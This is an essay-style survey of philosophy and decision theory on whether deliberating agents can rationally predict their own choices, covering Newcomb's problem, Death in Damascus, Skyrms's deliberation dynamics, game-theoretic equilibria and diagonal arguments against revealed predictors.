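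Joyce describes deliberation as a series of such changes. Say the red and the white seem equally good at first, so you are equally confident of deciding on each. You then learn that the kitchen is serving fish. The white now looks better, your confidence that you will decide on it rises, and you have decided once you are certain. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if the beliefs weren't self-fulfilling. He also insists that your confidence should follow the merits of the wines, and that being likely to choose the white is never a reason to choose it.

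Joyce took the idea of self-fulfilling belief from David Velleman, who thinks such beliefs give agents "epistemic freedom", the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains this with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. Velleman thinks that agents also have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will stay up, this desire gives her an extra motive to do so, which may be enough to keep her in her chair. The same applies if she comes to believe that she will go to bed. Whichever belief she forms will be true, provided that nothing prevents her from getting up. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, summarises the theory by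 describing an intention as a belief that you will do something because you have that belief.

Velleman thinks someone can have this freedom even with conclusive evidence about what will happen. In another of his examples, a doctor saying where a nurse will take a patient can name any of several places and be right, because she will go wherever he says. He may already have conclusive evidence about where the patient will be taken, perhaps because he knows which instruction he will give. He would still have been right if he had named another of them.

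Jenann Ismael, like Joyce, takes a decision to be a belief about the decision itself rather than about the act. She compares it to promising. Saying "I promise" makes it true that you have promised, and nobody could prove you wrong by pointing out that you rarely make promises. On this account, having the belief is the same as having decided, so Tamsin's belief can be true without a desire to know what she is doing, though something else still has to get her out of the chair.

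Fernandes objects that these beliefs are justified only once someone has formed them. Before Tamsin decides, her evidence supports the claim that she will stay up if she believes she will, but not the claim that she will stay up. Her wish to finish the chapter is a reason to stay up, but not evidence that she will. To move from that wish to the belief that she will stay up, she would have to be able to believe at will, and Fernandes argues that Velleman, Joyce and Ismael never explain this ability.

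Liu and Price raise a similar difficulty for Joyce, using a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but before the coin lands, that doesn't entitle anyone to ignore evidence that it is biased. Joyce could answer that you control your decision, while nobody controls the toss. That is a good reason not to let a forecast settle your decision, but it doesn't give you reason to think the forecast was unjustified before you decided.

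### Whether the disagreement is about words

Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about terminology. Both accept that a person who is choosing has a state of mind that grows stronger as she settles on the white, and that evidence about her habits shouldn't control it. Joyce calls this state a belief that she is deciding on the white. Levi, as Liu and Price read him, would call it an intention. Joyce says that deliberation requires prediction, meaning that it involves forming this special kind of belief, while Levi says that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning prediction from ordinary evidence.

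The word "agent" raises a similar problem. If you and the digital assistant in your pocket count as one agent, that agent has the missing credence and doesn't ignore the evidence for it. Liu and Price reply on Moran's behalf that the assistant isn't part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for what you decide. They compare it to someone at a tennis match who isn't an umpire but predicts the result of an electronic line review, perhaps very accurately.

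This resolves only part of the dispute. Joyce holds that you may ignore the evidence, whereas Levi holds that assigning probabilities to your options "ought to be disallowed". Joyce's thesis therefore allows a diner to remain 90 per cent confident that she will order the red while she reads the list, but Levi's rule does not. Liu and Price suggest that Joyce's thesis is too weak, since on Moran's picture a deliberator no longer has the option of using the evidence. But that is a substantial claim about deliberation, and redefining "prediction" doesn't establish it.

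Joyce and Levi would also disagree about someone who has conclusive evidence that she will order the red. Joyce follows Velleman in thinking that she remains free to believe she is deciding on the white, whatever other evidence she has. Levi thinks that if she fully believes she will order the red, the white is no longer an option for her. Price has treated the two positions as different ways of expressing the same idea, but Fernandes uses cases like this to argue that they are different theories.

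Hájek's objection to the thesis still holds after the change of terms, because Liu and Price allow a deliberator to keep a credence she had before she started deliberating, as long as it has been sidelined. Price had earlier suggested that such credences are "muted": they exist but don't guide the decision. Hájek rightly replied that muted credences are still credences, so Price was retreating from the thesis. Liu and Price have moved the discussion from whether a deliberator has a credence to what she may do with it, which matters more to someone who has to choose.

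### Authority and being a mere object

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues more directly from an agent's authority over her own actions. In a passage Hájek quotes, Price says this authority "trumps" any merely predictive claim to know what she will do, which makes the claim unjustified. In earlier work he went further, saying that from the agent's own perspective there is no evidence about how she will choose, so she has nothing to ignore.

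Hájek replies that your past orders and your present leanings are evidence about your choice. Even with no evidence, you might reasonably start with a credence. At a fork in a maze, for example, you could give one-half to going left and one-half to going right. As for authority, he thinks Price has the asymmetry backwards. If you have information about your choice that others lack, you have more reason than they do to form a credence about it.

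Price could say that your authority consists in being able to settle the matter, which isn't a kind of information. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. At a tennis match, the line review has final authority over whether the ball was in. A spectator who saw the ball clearly can reasonably be 80 per cent confident of the result before it appears, even if the ruling then goes the other way. Likewise, being able to settle your order means that your decision will override any forecast, whether yours or a friend's, but it doesn't show that the forecast was unjustified at the time.

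Jennie Louise discussed another argument in 2009, without clearly endorsing it. To deliberate, you have to assume that you are an agent who can act on reasons. To predict your choice, according to the argument, you have to regard yourself as merely an object moved by causes outside your control. You can't consistently do both. Louise responded that agency comes in degrees.

Hájek points out that the argument would also apply to your friends. A friend who expects you to order the red because you like it with beef is relying on your ability to act on reasons. She isn't treating you as an object, and it is hard to see why you would be treating yourself as one if you made the same prediction. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, accepts the comparison but thinks that someone who only predicts your behaviour does ignore your agency. She considers this harmless because the predictor isn't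 trying to decide what you should do. But if you predict your own choice while you are making it, you risk treating something that is up to you as though it weren't.

### Promising to quit smoking

Vavova also criticises Hájek for choosing easy examples, such as ordering red wine, where little can stop you from doing what you have decided to do. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) asks what you should believe about your future when you decide to quit smoking, or promise to be with your spouse for the rest of your life, and have evidence that such things are difficult.

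Suppose a smoker is about to promise her husband that she will quit, and she knows that 30 per cent of attempts like hers succeed. Believing that she will quit would go against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably fail, her promise seems insincere. Vavova argues that if Hájek were right, people in this position would have to be irrational, be insincere, or give up on difficult commitments.

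Marušić's comparison of two people who want to run a marathon helps explain why a deliberator may set aside evidence about her own choice. One has kept 30 per cent of his past exercise resolutions. The other always keeps his, but needs to win a place in a lottery that gives him a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner can decide to keep training, while the second can't decide to win the lottery. If the first runner thinks of his training as a lottery, he is mistaken about what he controls, and the mistake may cause him to fail. On this account, he should decide whether to train by considering his reasons for running rather than the odds.

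Vavova doesn't think a smoker who wants to quit should ignore the odds completely. A smoker who ignores how often people fail may try to stop suddenly, with no support, in the most stressful month of her year. Vavova therefore says that deliberation "complicates" prediction rather than crowding it out, which departs from Marušić's 2015 book. She suggests two ways of making this precise. A person might accept that the objective chance of success is 30 per cent but have a higher credence because success is up to her. Or she might treat the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and so be less sure that 30 per cent is the right figure.

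The wine example helps to show a problem with the first suggestion. Your record of ordering red isn't evidence about what happens on evenings when you decide on the white. Once you decide on it, you will almost certainly order it, whatever your record. But the smoker's record covers people who had already decided to quit, and whose success was as much up to them as hers is up to her. Her decision puts her among those people, so it gives her no reason to expect a better than 30 per cent chance of success. Joyce's condition for control also fails, because the probability that she quits given that she decides to is 0.3, not 1. Joyce himself says that evidential autonomy doesn't extend to acts that will result from future deliberation, and most of quitting consists of such acts.

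Greater confidence wouldn't change this unless it raised her chance of success enormously. Suppose being sure of success raised her chance from 30 to 40 per cent. She would have a reason to want to be sure, but people who were sure would still be wrong six times out of ten. Velleman's epistemic freedom covers beliefs that make themselves true, and being sure of success usually wouldn't make her succeed.

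She also needs the 30 per cent in order to choose well. Say that quitting for good is worth 100 to her, a failed attempt costs her 10, and a support programme would raise her chance of success to 50 per cent at an extra cost of 5. Then:

EU(quit alone) = 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23

EU(join the programme) = 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 40

She should join the programme. If she ignored the record and assumed that she would succeed either way, quitting alone would seem worth 100 and the programme only 95, so she would choose the worse plan. Levi and Spohn can accept the calculation that favours the programme, since 0.3 and 0.5 are probabilities of an outcome given an act, which the strong thesis doesn't rule out. So even if the strong thesis is true, it doesn't permit her to ignore how often people like her fail.

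The record has a different role when she is holding a cigarette and deciding whether to light it. *Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson, 2017) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, which comes from not having used one's power to decide. Her uncertainty about whether she will light this cigarette is mostly agentive, and she can end it by putting the cigarette back in the packet. If she thinks, "People like me always give in, so I may as well smoke it," she is using a forecast as an excuse. Other smokers' failures don't make this cigarette any better for her. She can legitimately set the record aside here, as long as she is able to put the cigarette down. Hansson notes that people often can't tell whether they now control their future actions, and a craving may make this hard to judge even for the next minute.

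A record can also be a poor guide because of what it measures. Vavova discusses a woman considering a career in philosophy, where women hold an estimated 16.6 per cent of full-time jobs. Bias and isolation may help to explain that figure, which isn't her own chance of success. She has reason to look for a supportive department, but the figure doesn't measure her resolve.

Hieronymi remarks that it may be reasonable to swim for the shore even with no hope of reaching it. If so, sincere effort doesn't require believing that one will succeed, and the smoker can wholeheartedly resolve to quit while thinking that she will probably fail. Marušić's puzzle is harder for promises than for private resolutions, because her husband may rely on a promise, and "I promise to quit, but I probably won't" would give him little to rely on. If she tells him that he can count on her never smoking again, she claims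 a certainty that neither her evidence nor her decision supports. She could instead tell him the odds and promise to join the programme on Monday, which she can be nearly certain of doing once she has decided to.

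## Decision theories that use probabilities of one's own acts

Whether Spohn is right that act credences are no use in choosing depends on how a person calculates the value of an option. The calculation for the red and the white wine needed only the probability of beef, because what the kitchen sends out has nothing to do with which wine you order. In other choices, your act is evidence about the facts that determine how well it turns out. The two main decision theories treat this evidence differently, and only one of them never needs a probability for the act.

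### Evidential and causal decision theory

Frank Arntzenius illustrates the problem with a baseball bet in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008). Harry is 90 per cent confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox, and he must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If he divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet has an expected value of −0.7.

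But Harry could also divide the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". In either case he ends up a dollar better off with the Red Sox bet, so that bet looks better whatever probabilities he uses. Choosing it is clearly a mistake, since he is much more likely to win if he bets on the Yankees.

Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey set out in 1965, avoids the mistake by using the probability of each state of the world S given the act A:

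V(A) = the sum over all states of P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Harry's probability of winning is 0.9 if he bets on the Yankees and 0.1 if he bets on the Red Sox. Using these probabilities, he gets an expected utility of 0.7 for the Yankees bet and −0.7 for the Red Sox bet, however he divides the possibilities. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* treats this method as an improvement on Savage's theory because it covers cases where the states depend probabilistically on the acts.

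Causal decision theory uses unconditional probabilities, but only for states that the agent can't influence. Each such state K settles what every act would bring about:

CU(A) = the sum over all such states of P(K) × U(A and K)

Harry can't influence who wins the game, so "the Yankees win" qualifies as a state, but "I win my bet" doesn't.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time. On evidential theory, taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. On causal theory, you should take both, because the contents of the closed box are already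 fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes such problems as ones where you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions that you would promote or prevent if you could.

### Where the act's probability comes in

Jeffrey used the standard definition of conditional probability:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

If you have no probability for A, this ratio is undefined, and so is the evidential value of A. Hájek uses this point to answer Spohn's argument that an agent's credences about its own acts play no part in choosing.

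However, this answer is weak because Hájek himself rejects the ratio definition. He prefers to treat conditional probability as primitive, so you can have a probability for S given A without calculating it from other probabilities. One of his reasons is that the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even if the proposition has no probability of its own. In Newcomb's problem, you would then need only the 0.9 and the 0.1, which describe the predictor. Even on the ratio definition, changing P(A) from 0.2 to 0.8 makes no difference as long as P(S | A) stays the same.

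It is harder to remove act credences from causal theory. If the state is correlated with your choice, the probability calculus gives

P(K) = P(K | A) × P(A) + P(K | not-A) × P(not-A).

In Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent accurate predictor, if you are 30 per cent likely to take only the closed box, the probability that it contains the million is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Hájek points out that if you have no probability for your act, you have none for the state (whether the box contains the million), and so neither option has a causal value. Primitive conditional probabilities don't solve this, because the causal formula uses the unconditional probability of the state, P(K).

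In Newcomb's problem the gap doesn't affect the choice, since taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever P(K) is. It matters only when the better act depends on the state.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a choice like this in 1978. Suppose you are in Damascus and can either stay or go to Aleppo. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has predicted which city you will choose, and Death is already waiting in that city. You die if you meet him. Surviving is worth 10 to you, dying is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1.

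Let p be your credence that you will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. You survive in Aleppo if he is in Damascus, and the other way round, so:

CU(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

CU(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

If you are sure that you will go to Aleppo, going is worth 0 and staying is worth 9. If you are sure that you will stay, staying is worth 1 and going is worth 8. So deciding on either city gives you a reason to prefer the other. The two options are equally good only when p, your probability of going, is 7/16, or about 0.44, and each is then worth 4.5.

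Evidential theory avoids the difficulty because it doesn't need a value for p. You have a 10 per cent chance of surviving given either act, so going is worth 0 and staying is worth 1, and you should stay.

A causal theorist who rejects act credences could try judging each act by its worst case instead. Going is worth at least 0, its value when p is 1, and staying is worth at least 1, its value when p is 0, so this rule would also lead you to stay. But the theorist would then give up maximising causal expected utility in exactly the cases where the state is uncertain because the choice is uncertain.

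### Deliberation as a series of changes in credence

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms includes the probabilities you assign to your own acts in the calculation and lets them change as you deliberate. Pacuit calls this "information feedback" in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (2012), because deliberating gives you new information about what you will do.

One of Skyrms's rules works as follows. You first find the average value of your options, weighted by your credence in each. An option that is worth more than the average has a gain equal to the difference, and any other option has a gain of 0. Your new credence in going to Aleppo is then

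new p = (k × p + gain of Aleppo) / (k + the sum of both gains),

where k is a constant that makes you change your credences more slowly the higher it is.

Suppose p is 0.2 and k is 10. Going is worth 6.4 and staying is worth 2.6, so the average is 0.2 × 6.4 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.36. Going therefore has a gain of 3.04, and your new credence is (2 + 3.04) / (10 + 3.04), or about 0.39. If you start at 0.8 instead, staying is worth 7.4 and going only 1.6. Staying has a gain of 4.64, and your credence in going falls to 8 / 14.64, or about 0.55. Repeating the calculation gives:

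| Number of revisions | p, starting from 0.2 | p, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.462 |

Both series approach 7/16. At that point neither option is worth more than the average, so the rule leaves your credences unchanged and they are in equilibrium.

You won't reach an equilibrium if you react too strongly. With k at 1, your credence jumps from 0.2 to about 0.80, then to 0.14, then to 0.83, and keeps swinging. The instructions for *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online calculator for the rule, recommend increasing k if this happens. According to *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms based this rule on a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. His other main rule comes from evolutionary game theory.

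You combine p with the predictor's reliability to work out where Death probably is, as you would a credence. Liu and Price might object that p is really the strength of an intention, since it rises because an option looks better. But if p only measured how strongly you intended to go, you would still need to know how likely you were to go before you could use the predictor's record.

Arntzenius builds a theory of rational choice, deliberational decision theory, on Skyrms's idea. He proves that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in your credences lead to small changes in the revised ones. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that such a continuous rule leaves at least one set of credences unchanged. He thinks an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and in one with the highest utility if there are several. She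 doesn't have to go through the revisions, since she would have no reason to start with the wrong credences.

### What an undecided agent does

In game theory, a mixed decision is a decision to do certain acts with certain probabilities. Arntzenius tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision just means having those probabilities as your credences at the end of rational deliberation. His theory therefore evaluates your credences about your acts, not the acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". He rejects the view that at 7/16 you should leave the choice to a random device that sends you to Aleppo with that probability, because people rarely have such a device, and because having one would give you extra options and so a different decision.

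It is odder in another of his examples, which he takes from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He starts out 1 per cent confident that he is a psychopath. Conditional on pressing, his confidence is 90 per cent, and conditional on not pressing, it is zero. At first, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Once he is sure that he will press, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 (Arntzenius gives −80). In equilibrium, both options are worth 0, so Johnny's credence in being a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence in pressing is (1/11) / 0.9, or 10/99. (Arntzenius gives 10/110, which doesn't fit his own figures.) Johnny finishes deliberating with a credence of about 10 per cent that he will press the button, and the theory doesn't settle whether he should.

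In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz objects that decision theory should connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, and ideally provide instructions for building an ideal agent. One could add the rule that you act once you are certain what you will do, but in Death in Damascus you are never certain. Schwarz suggests treating indecision as a mental state that leads to one act or the other by something like chance. If you are undecided and give going to Aleppo a probability of 7/16, you would then go there seven times out of sixteen.

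This creates a new problem if the predictor can also foresee how your indecision ends. If she is still right 90 per cent of the time, you have a 10 per cent chance of surviving and a 7/16 chance of paying for the journey, so remaining undecided is worth 1 − 7/16, or about 0.56. Going straight to Aleppo or firmly deciding to stay would each be worth 4.5 by the causal calculation. You would rather do either than remain undecided, but as soon as you decided on one you would prefer the other. Schwarz isn't sure whether every choice is then irrational, decision theory has no answer, or there should be a backup rule.

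A causal theorist could say that at 7/16 you may rationally pick either act, because both are worth 4.5, although you will regret your choice as soon as you know what it is. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post describes a version of causal theory that doesn't require equilibrium. On that version, you may do whatever is worth most by your credences at the time, so if you had to act at p = 0.2 you should go to Aleppo. On both versions, you still use a credence about your act to work out what each act is worth.

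### The costs of having no act credences

Hájek thinks that missing act credences also cause trouble outside decision theory. He objects that they would vanish and return without new evidence, which conflicts with conditionalization. Under this Bayesian rule, a person who learns only E should set her new credence in X to her old credence in X given E.

Primitive conditional probabilities solve only part of the problem. When you learn that you have ordered the red, you can update using your old probability of a headache given that order, even if the order itself had no probability. But conditionalizing never removes a credence, so it can't explain why your credence in ordering the red would disappear.

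The strong thesis also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your current credence to equal the credence you expect to have later. This afternoon you may be 50 per cent confident that you will order the red wine, but on the strong thesis you should expect to have no credence about it at seven o'clock, when you will be choosing from the wine list.

A defender could answer that Reflection has exceptions anyway, since Arntzenius accepts that memory loss can lead to a violation. The defender could also say that both principles apply only to settled opinions. But Miss Marple's opinion became unsettled because of new evidence, and an agent gets no new evidence by starting to choose.

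Hájek also thinks that people compare the probabilities of their options while deliberating. Suppose you are choosing between jobs at two universities, and one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. You would naturally think you are now more likely to take that job, even though you haven't decided. A defender of the opposing view could say that you have only become more inclined to take it. That explains why you find the job more attractive. But your partner may want to know whether you are now more likely to move, and the answer seems to be yes.

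Gaps also spread to other propositions, as in the headache case. In one example, Hájek is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday and believes that he will choose the same next Tuesday. A credence about next week's dinner would then give him the same credence about tonight's. Levi allows people to predict their future choices, but Hájek couldn't make this prediction without also predicting his present choice. The same goes for predicting the choice of a twin who he thinks will choose as he does.

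Entailments cause a similar problem. If an agent is 90 per cent confident that he will go somewhere on holiday, he can be at most 90 per cent confident that he will go on holiday to Italy. That gives him a range of probabilities for an option, which Levi also rules out.

Defenders can accept these gaps, as Hájek acknowledges. To choose a wine, you need only the probability of a headache given each wine, and the strong thesis allows these conditional probabilities. Defenders can also handle Hájek's example of an offer that pays a million dollars if some proposition without a probability is true, and nothing otherwise. The offer has no expected utility, but you should accept it because you can't lose. These answers don't help a causal theorist in Death in Damascus, where neither act is better in every state and the value of each depends on how probable it is, unconditionally, that Death is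 in each city.

Hájek's hardest case is a variant of his example of someone who discovers that she is the agent whose choice she has been predicting. Suppose you know a great deal about two people, one in a blue coat and one in a grey coat, who are each choosing a wine. You know that you are one of them but not which. If you have credences about what each will order, one of those credences is about your own order, but you don't know which. If you think you are equally likely to be either person, you have no reason to drop only one credence, so you would have to drop both to avoid having a credence about your own order.

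A defender could say that the thesis covers only thoughts of the form "I will order the red", so you may still have a credence about what the person in the blue coat will order. But suppose you are 99.9 per cent sure that you are that person, and 70 per cent confident that the person in the blue coat will order the red. The two propositions can differ only if you are wrong about who you are, so your credence that you will order the red must be between 69.9 and 70.1 per cent. The defender must either allow you a credence within this narrow range or rule out a credence about someone who might be a stranger.

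### Spohn's later view

Spohn avoids most of these problems by making a weaker claim. *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* restates his principle that a decision model must contain no probabilities for the acts being decided on. He also says that there is no blind spot, because once you have found the best option, you can easily predict that you will take it. The prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. Hájek's objections about conditionalization and Reflection don't affect this view, since it doesn't require anyone to lose a credence. Death in Damascus still affects it, because that case concerns what the model has to contain.

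Spohn changed his mind about Newcomb's problem. From 1976 he thought that causal decision theorists should take both boxes. He also thought they could answer people who won a million by taking one box by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he calls this answer self-pitying and argues that causal decision theorists should take only the closed box.

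He explains why with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and what you do at noon does not affect the payment. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

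Spohn's solution separates the decision from the act. An ordinary model contains the act of drinking, which can't affect the earlier scan. A reflexive decision model also contains the state of mind that leads to the act. If you decide before midnight and don't reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then worth the money minus a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink and go through with it.

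Newcomb's problem has the same structure if your decision, or your long-standing commitment, influences the prediction. If the prediction matches your decision 90 per cent of the time, deciding to take only the closed box is worth 900,000 and deciding to take both is worth 101,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, but Spohn derives them from ordinary causes that come before their effects.

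He doesn't think every correlation matters in this way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, then not smoking won't protect you, so he thinks you may smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer, you would have a reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Ellery Eells had earlier added the decision to the model of Newcomb's problem but assumed that some other factor caused both the decision and the prediction. On Eells's model you should take both boxes, because once you know your state of mind, the act gives you no more information about the prediction.

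Spohn's solution requires you to have decided before the prediction, but many people first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn suggests you may have been committed all along without having thought about it, just as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The account works better if the predictor has observed your settled habit of reasoning than if it somehow foresees a choice you first make at the boxes.

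The same treatment could resolve Death in Damascus. If your decision causes both your journey and the predictor's announcement, deciding to go is worth 0 and deciding to stay is worth 1, so you would stay without needing a probability for either decision. But this works only if the predictor responds to the decision. If she relies on something else that also influences your decision, the probability that Death is in Aleppo still depends on how likely you are to go there.

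### Players' probabilities for their own moves

Game theorists also use act credences. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Arntzenius reports Skyrms's result that if players start with the same credences about everyone's acts, treat the acts as independent and know each other's rules for revising credences, then their deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

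Correlated equilibrium is a more general idea, in which players base their moves on signals. Suppose two drivers approach a crossroads. If one goes and the other stops, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. Each gets 0 if both stop and −10 if both go. A traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, with equal probability. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who sees green should go, since she gets 2 instead of 0, and a driver who sees red should stop, since she gets 1 instead of −10.

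Hájek points out that the standard presentation assumes common knowledge of all the players' probabilities for all their possible acts. Each driver therefore has a credence of one-half that she herself will go. But a defender of the strong thesis could say that this is a credence about the light, which she has before she chooses. If a is the act her signal recommends, a′ is any alternative and b is what the other player does, the condition for equilibrium is

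the sum over b of P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ the sum over b of P(b | a) × U(a′, b).

A player can check this without knowing the probability of her own act, but a theorist needs that probability to describe the whole pattern of play.

Spohn's dependency equilibria differ in what a player assumes when she considers an alternative. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses the idea to argue that cooperation can be fully rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma that people play only once. Say two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a dependency equilibrium, a player evaluates each act by what the other player would probably do given that act:

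the sum over b of P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ the sum over b of P(b | a′) × U(a′, b).

Suppose each player is sure that both will cooperate, but also thinks that if she defected, the other would have defected too. She expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the test for that assumes the other would still cooperate if she defected, so she would expect 4 from defecting. Since defecting has probability 0 here, the ratio definition doesn't give a probability for the other's act given that she defects. Spohn obtains it as a limit, using probabilities in which her chance of defecting is positive but shrinks to 0.

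He uses reflexive decision theory to explain how the players' acts could depend on each other without either act causing the other. Their decisions have to be causally connected before they act, as they might be if the players had come to trust each other. Strangers without this connection would have no reason to expect their choices to match, and each would still do better by defecting.

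## The diagonal argument against a predictor whose forecast is revealed

In Newcomb's problem, the closed box hides the predictor's forecast until you have chosen. If the box were glass, you could see the forecast and do the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simple machine that does this too. It has a green light and a red light, and it takes in a forecast of which one it will flash. It flashes green if you feed it "red" and red if you feed it "green", so you can't feed it a correct forecast, even though you know exactly how it works.

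### The proof

Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green, and let P be any predictor that always gives 0 or 1 when asked what an agent will do. P could be a program, a psychologist or a brain scanner.

1. Build an agent D that receives P's answer about D and outputs the other value.
2. If P answers 0, D outputs 1.
3. If P answers 1, D outputs 0.
4. P has no other answers to give, so P is wrong about D.

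The first step is easy if someone hands D the forecast. If nobody does, D needs its own copy of P, and it has to ask that copy about itself. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, show how to write such a program. Every program has a number that encodes it, so one program can take another's number, or its own, as an input. Let P(s, i) be the predictor's forecast of what program s will output when given the input i. Then define the rebel program R by

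R(s) = 1 − P(s, s).

Given the number of any program, R computes P's forecast for that program running on its own number, and outputs the other value. When R is given its own number, r, it outputs 1 − P(r, r). But P(r, r) is the forecast of this output, so the forecast is wrong.

A table of P's forecasts shows why this is called a diagonal argument. Suppose the first three programs on the list get these forecasts:

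| | Given number 1 | Given number 2 | Given number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The forecasts on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, so R outputs 1, 0, 1 on the corresponding inputs. R has its own row further down the table, and where that row crosses the diagonal, R outputs the opposite of the forecast in the table.

### A predictor inside the agent

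The proof holds whether P is outside the agent or part of it. Suppose P is the agent's self-model, the part that represents its future outputs. Before each choice, the agent runs the self-model, reads the prediction and outputs the other value, so the self-model is wrong every time. A more detailed self-model wouldn't help, because the rest of the agent would reverse its predictions too.

So no agent can have a self-model that always finishes before the choice, is always right, and passes its answers to a mechanism that reverses them. An agent without such a mechanism can have an accurate self-model, for example if it flashes red whenever its self-model predicts red. The self-model is also right if it records the decision after the agent has made it.

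A contrary person might be unable to defy her own final forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) suggests that she may be unable to avoid accurately predicting her action between forming an intention and acting on it. Suppose she notices that she is about to order red wine and switches to white just to be contrary. She now expects to order white, and she does, so the forecast she holds when she orders is right even though her first one was wrong.

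### Turing's halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, which will happen. Suppose a program H could. You could then write a program K that takes a program's number and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own number. If H outputs yes, K runs forever, and if H outputs no, K stops. When K is given its own number, H's output about K is therefore wrong.

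Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that this has the same structure as the light box case. "Stops" and "runs forever" take the place of the two lights.

The results have different implications for a predictor that doesn't reveal its forecasts. If the predictor P always answers, the program R always finishes, so another program can find out what R does by running it. But running a program doesn't always show whether it will finish, because you may wait forever. Nayakar and Srikanth try to derive a limit on predicting choices from Turing's result. They imagine an agent that outputs 0 if a given program finishes and 1 if it doesn't. However, nobody can build an agent that does this for every program, since it would have to solve the halting problem to know when to output 1.

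The derivation does work for an agent that runs the program and outputs 0 if the program finishes. A predictor that could always predict whether such an agent will ever make a choice would solve the halting problem. No program can do this for every agent, even if it never reveals its forecasts. But this limit concerns whether an agent will decide at all, so it doesn't apply to agents that are sure to decide by a deadline.

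### What follows and what doesn't

The diagonal argument shows that for every predictor there is an agent that it gets wrong, but not that there is a single agent that every predictor gets wrong. R is built to do the opposite of what P predicts, so a second predictor Q can predict R perfectly by running P and reversing the answer. Someone could build an agent that does the opposite of what Q predicts, but it would be a different agent from R.

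The light box is slightly different because it doesn't contain a copy of any particular predictor. It falsifies every forecast that anyone feeds into it, but it doesn't respond to forecasts kept from it. A bystander who sees "red" go in and keeps quiet can correctly predict green. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that ignore forecasts or go along with them.

Askell describes the conflict as three assumptions that can't all be true. One process always predicts correctly, another always does something other than what it is told it will do, and the second process runs using the first one's forecast. In practice, at least one of these things has to happen:

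- The predictor gives a wrong answer.
- The predictor gives no answer, either because it declines to or because its calculation never finishes.
- The forecast doesn't reach the agent before it acts.
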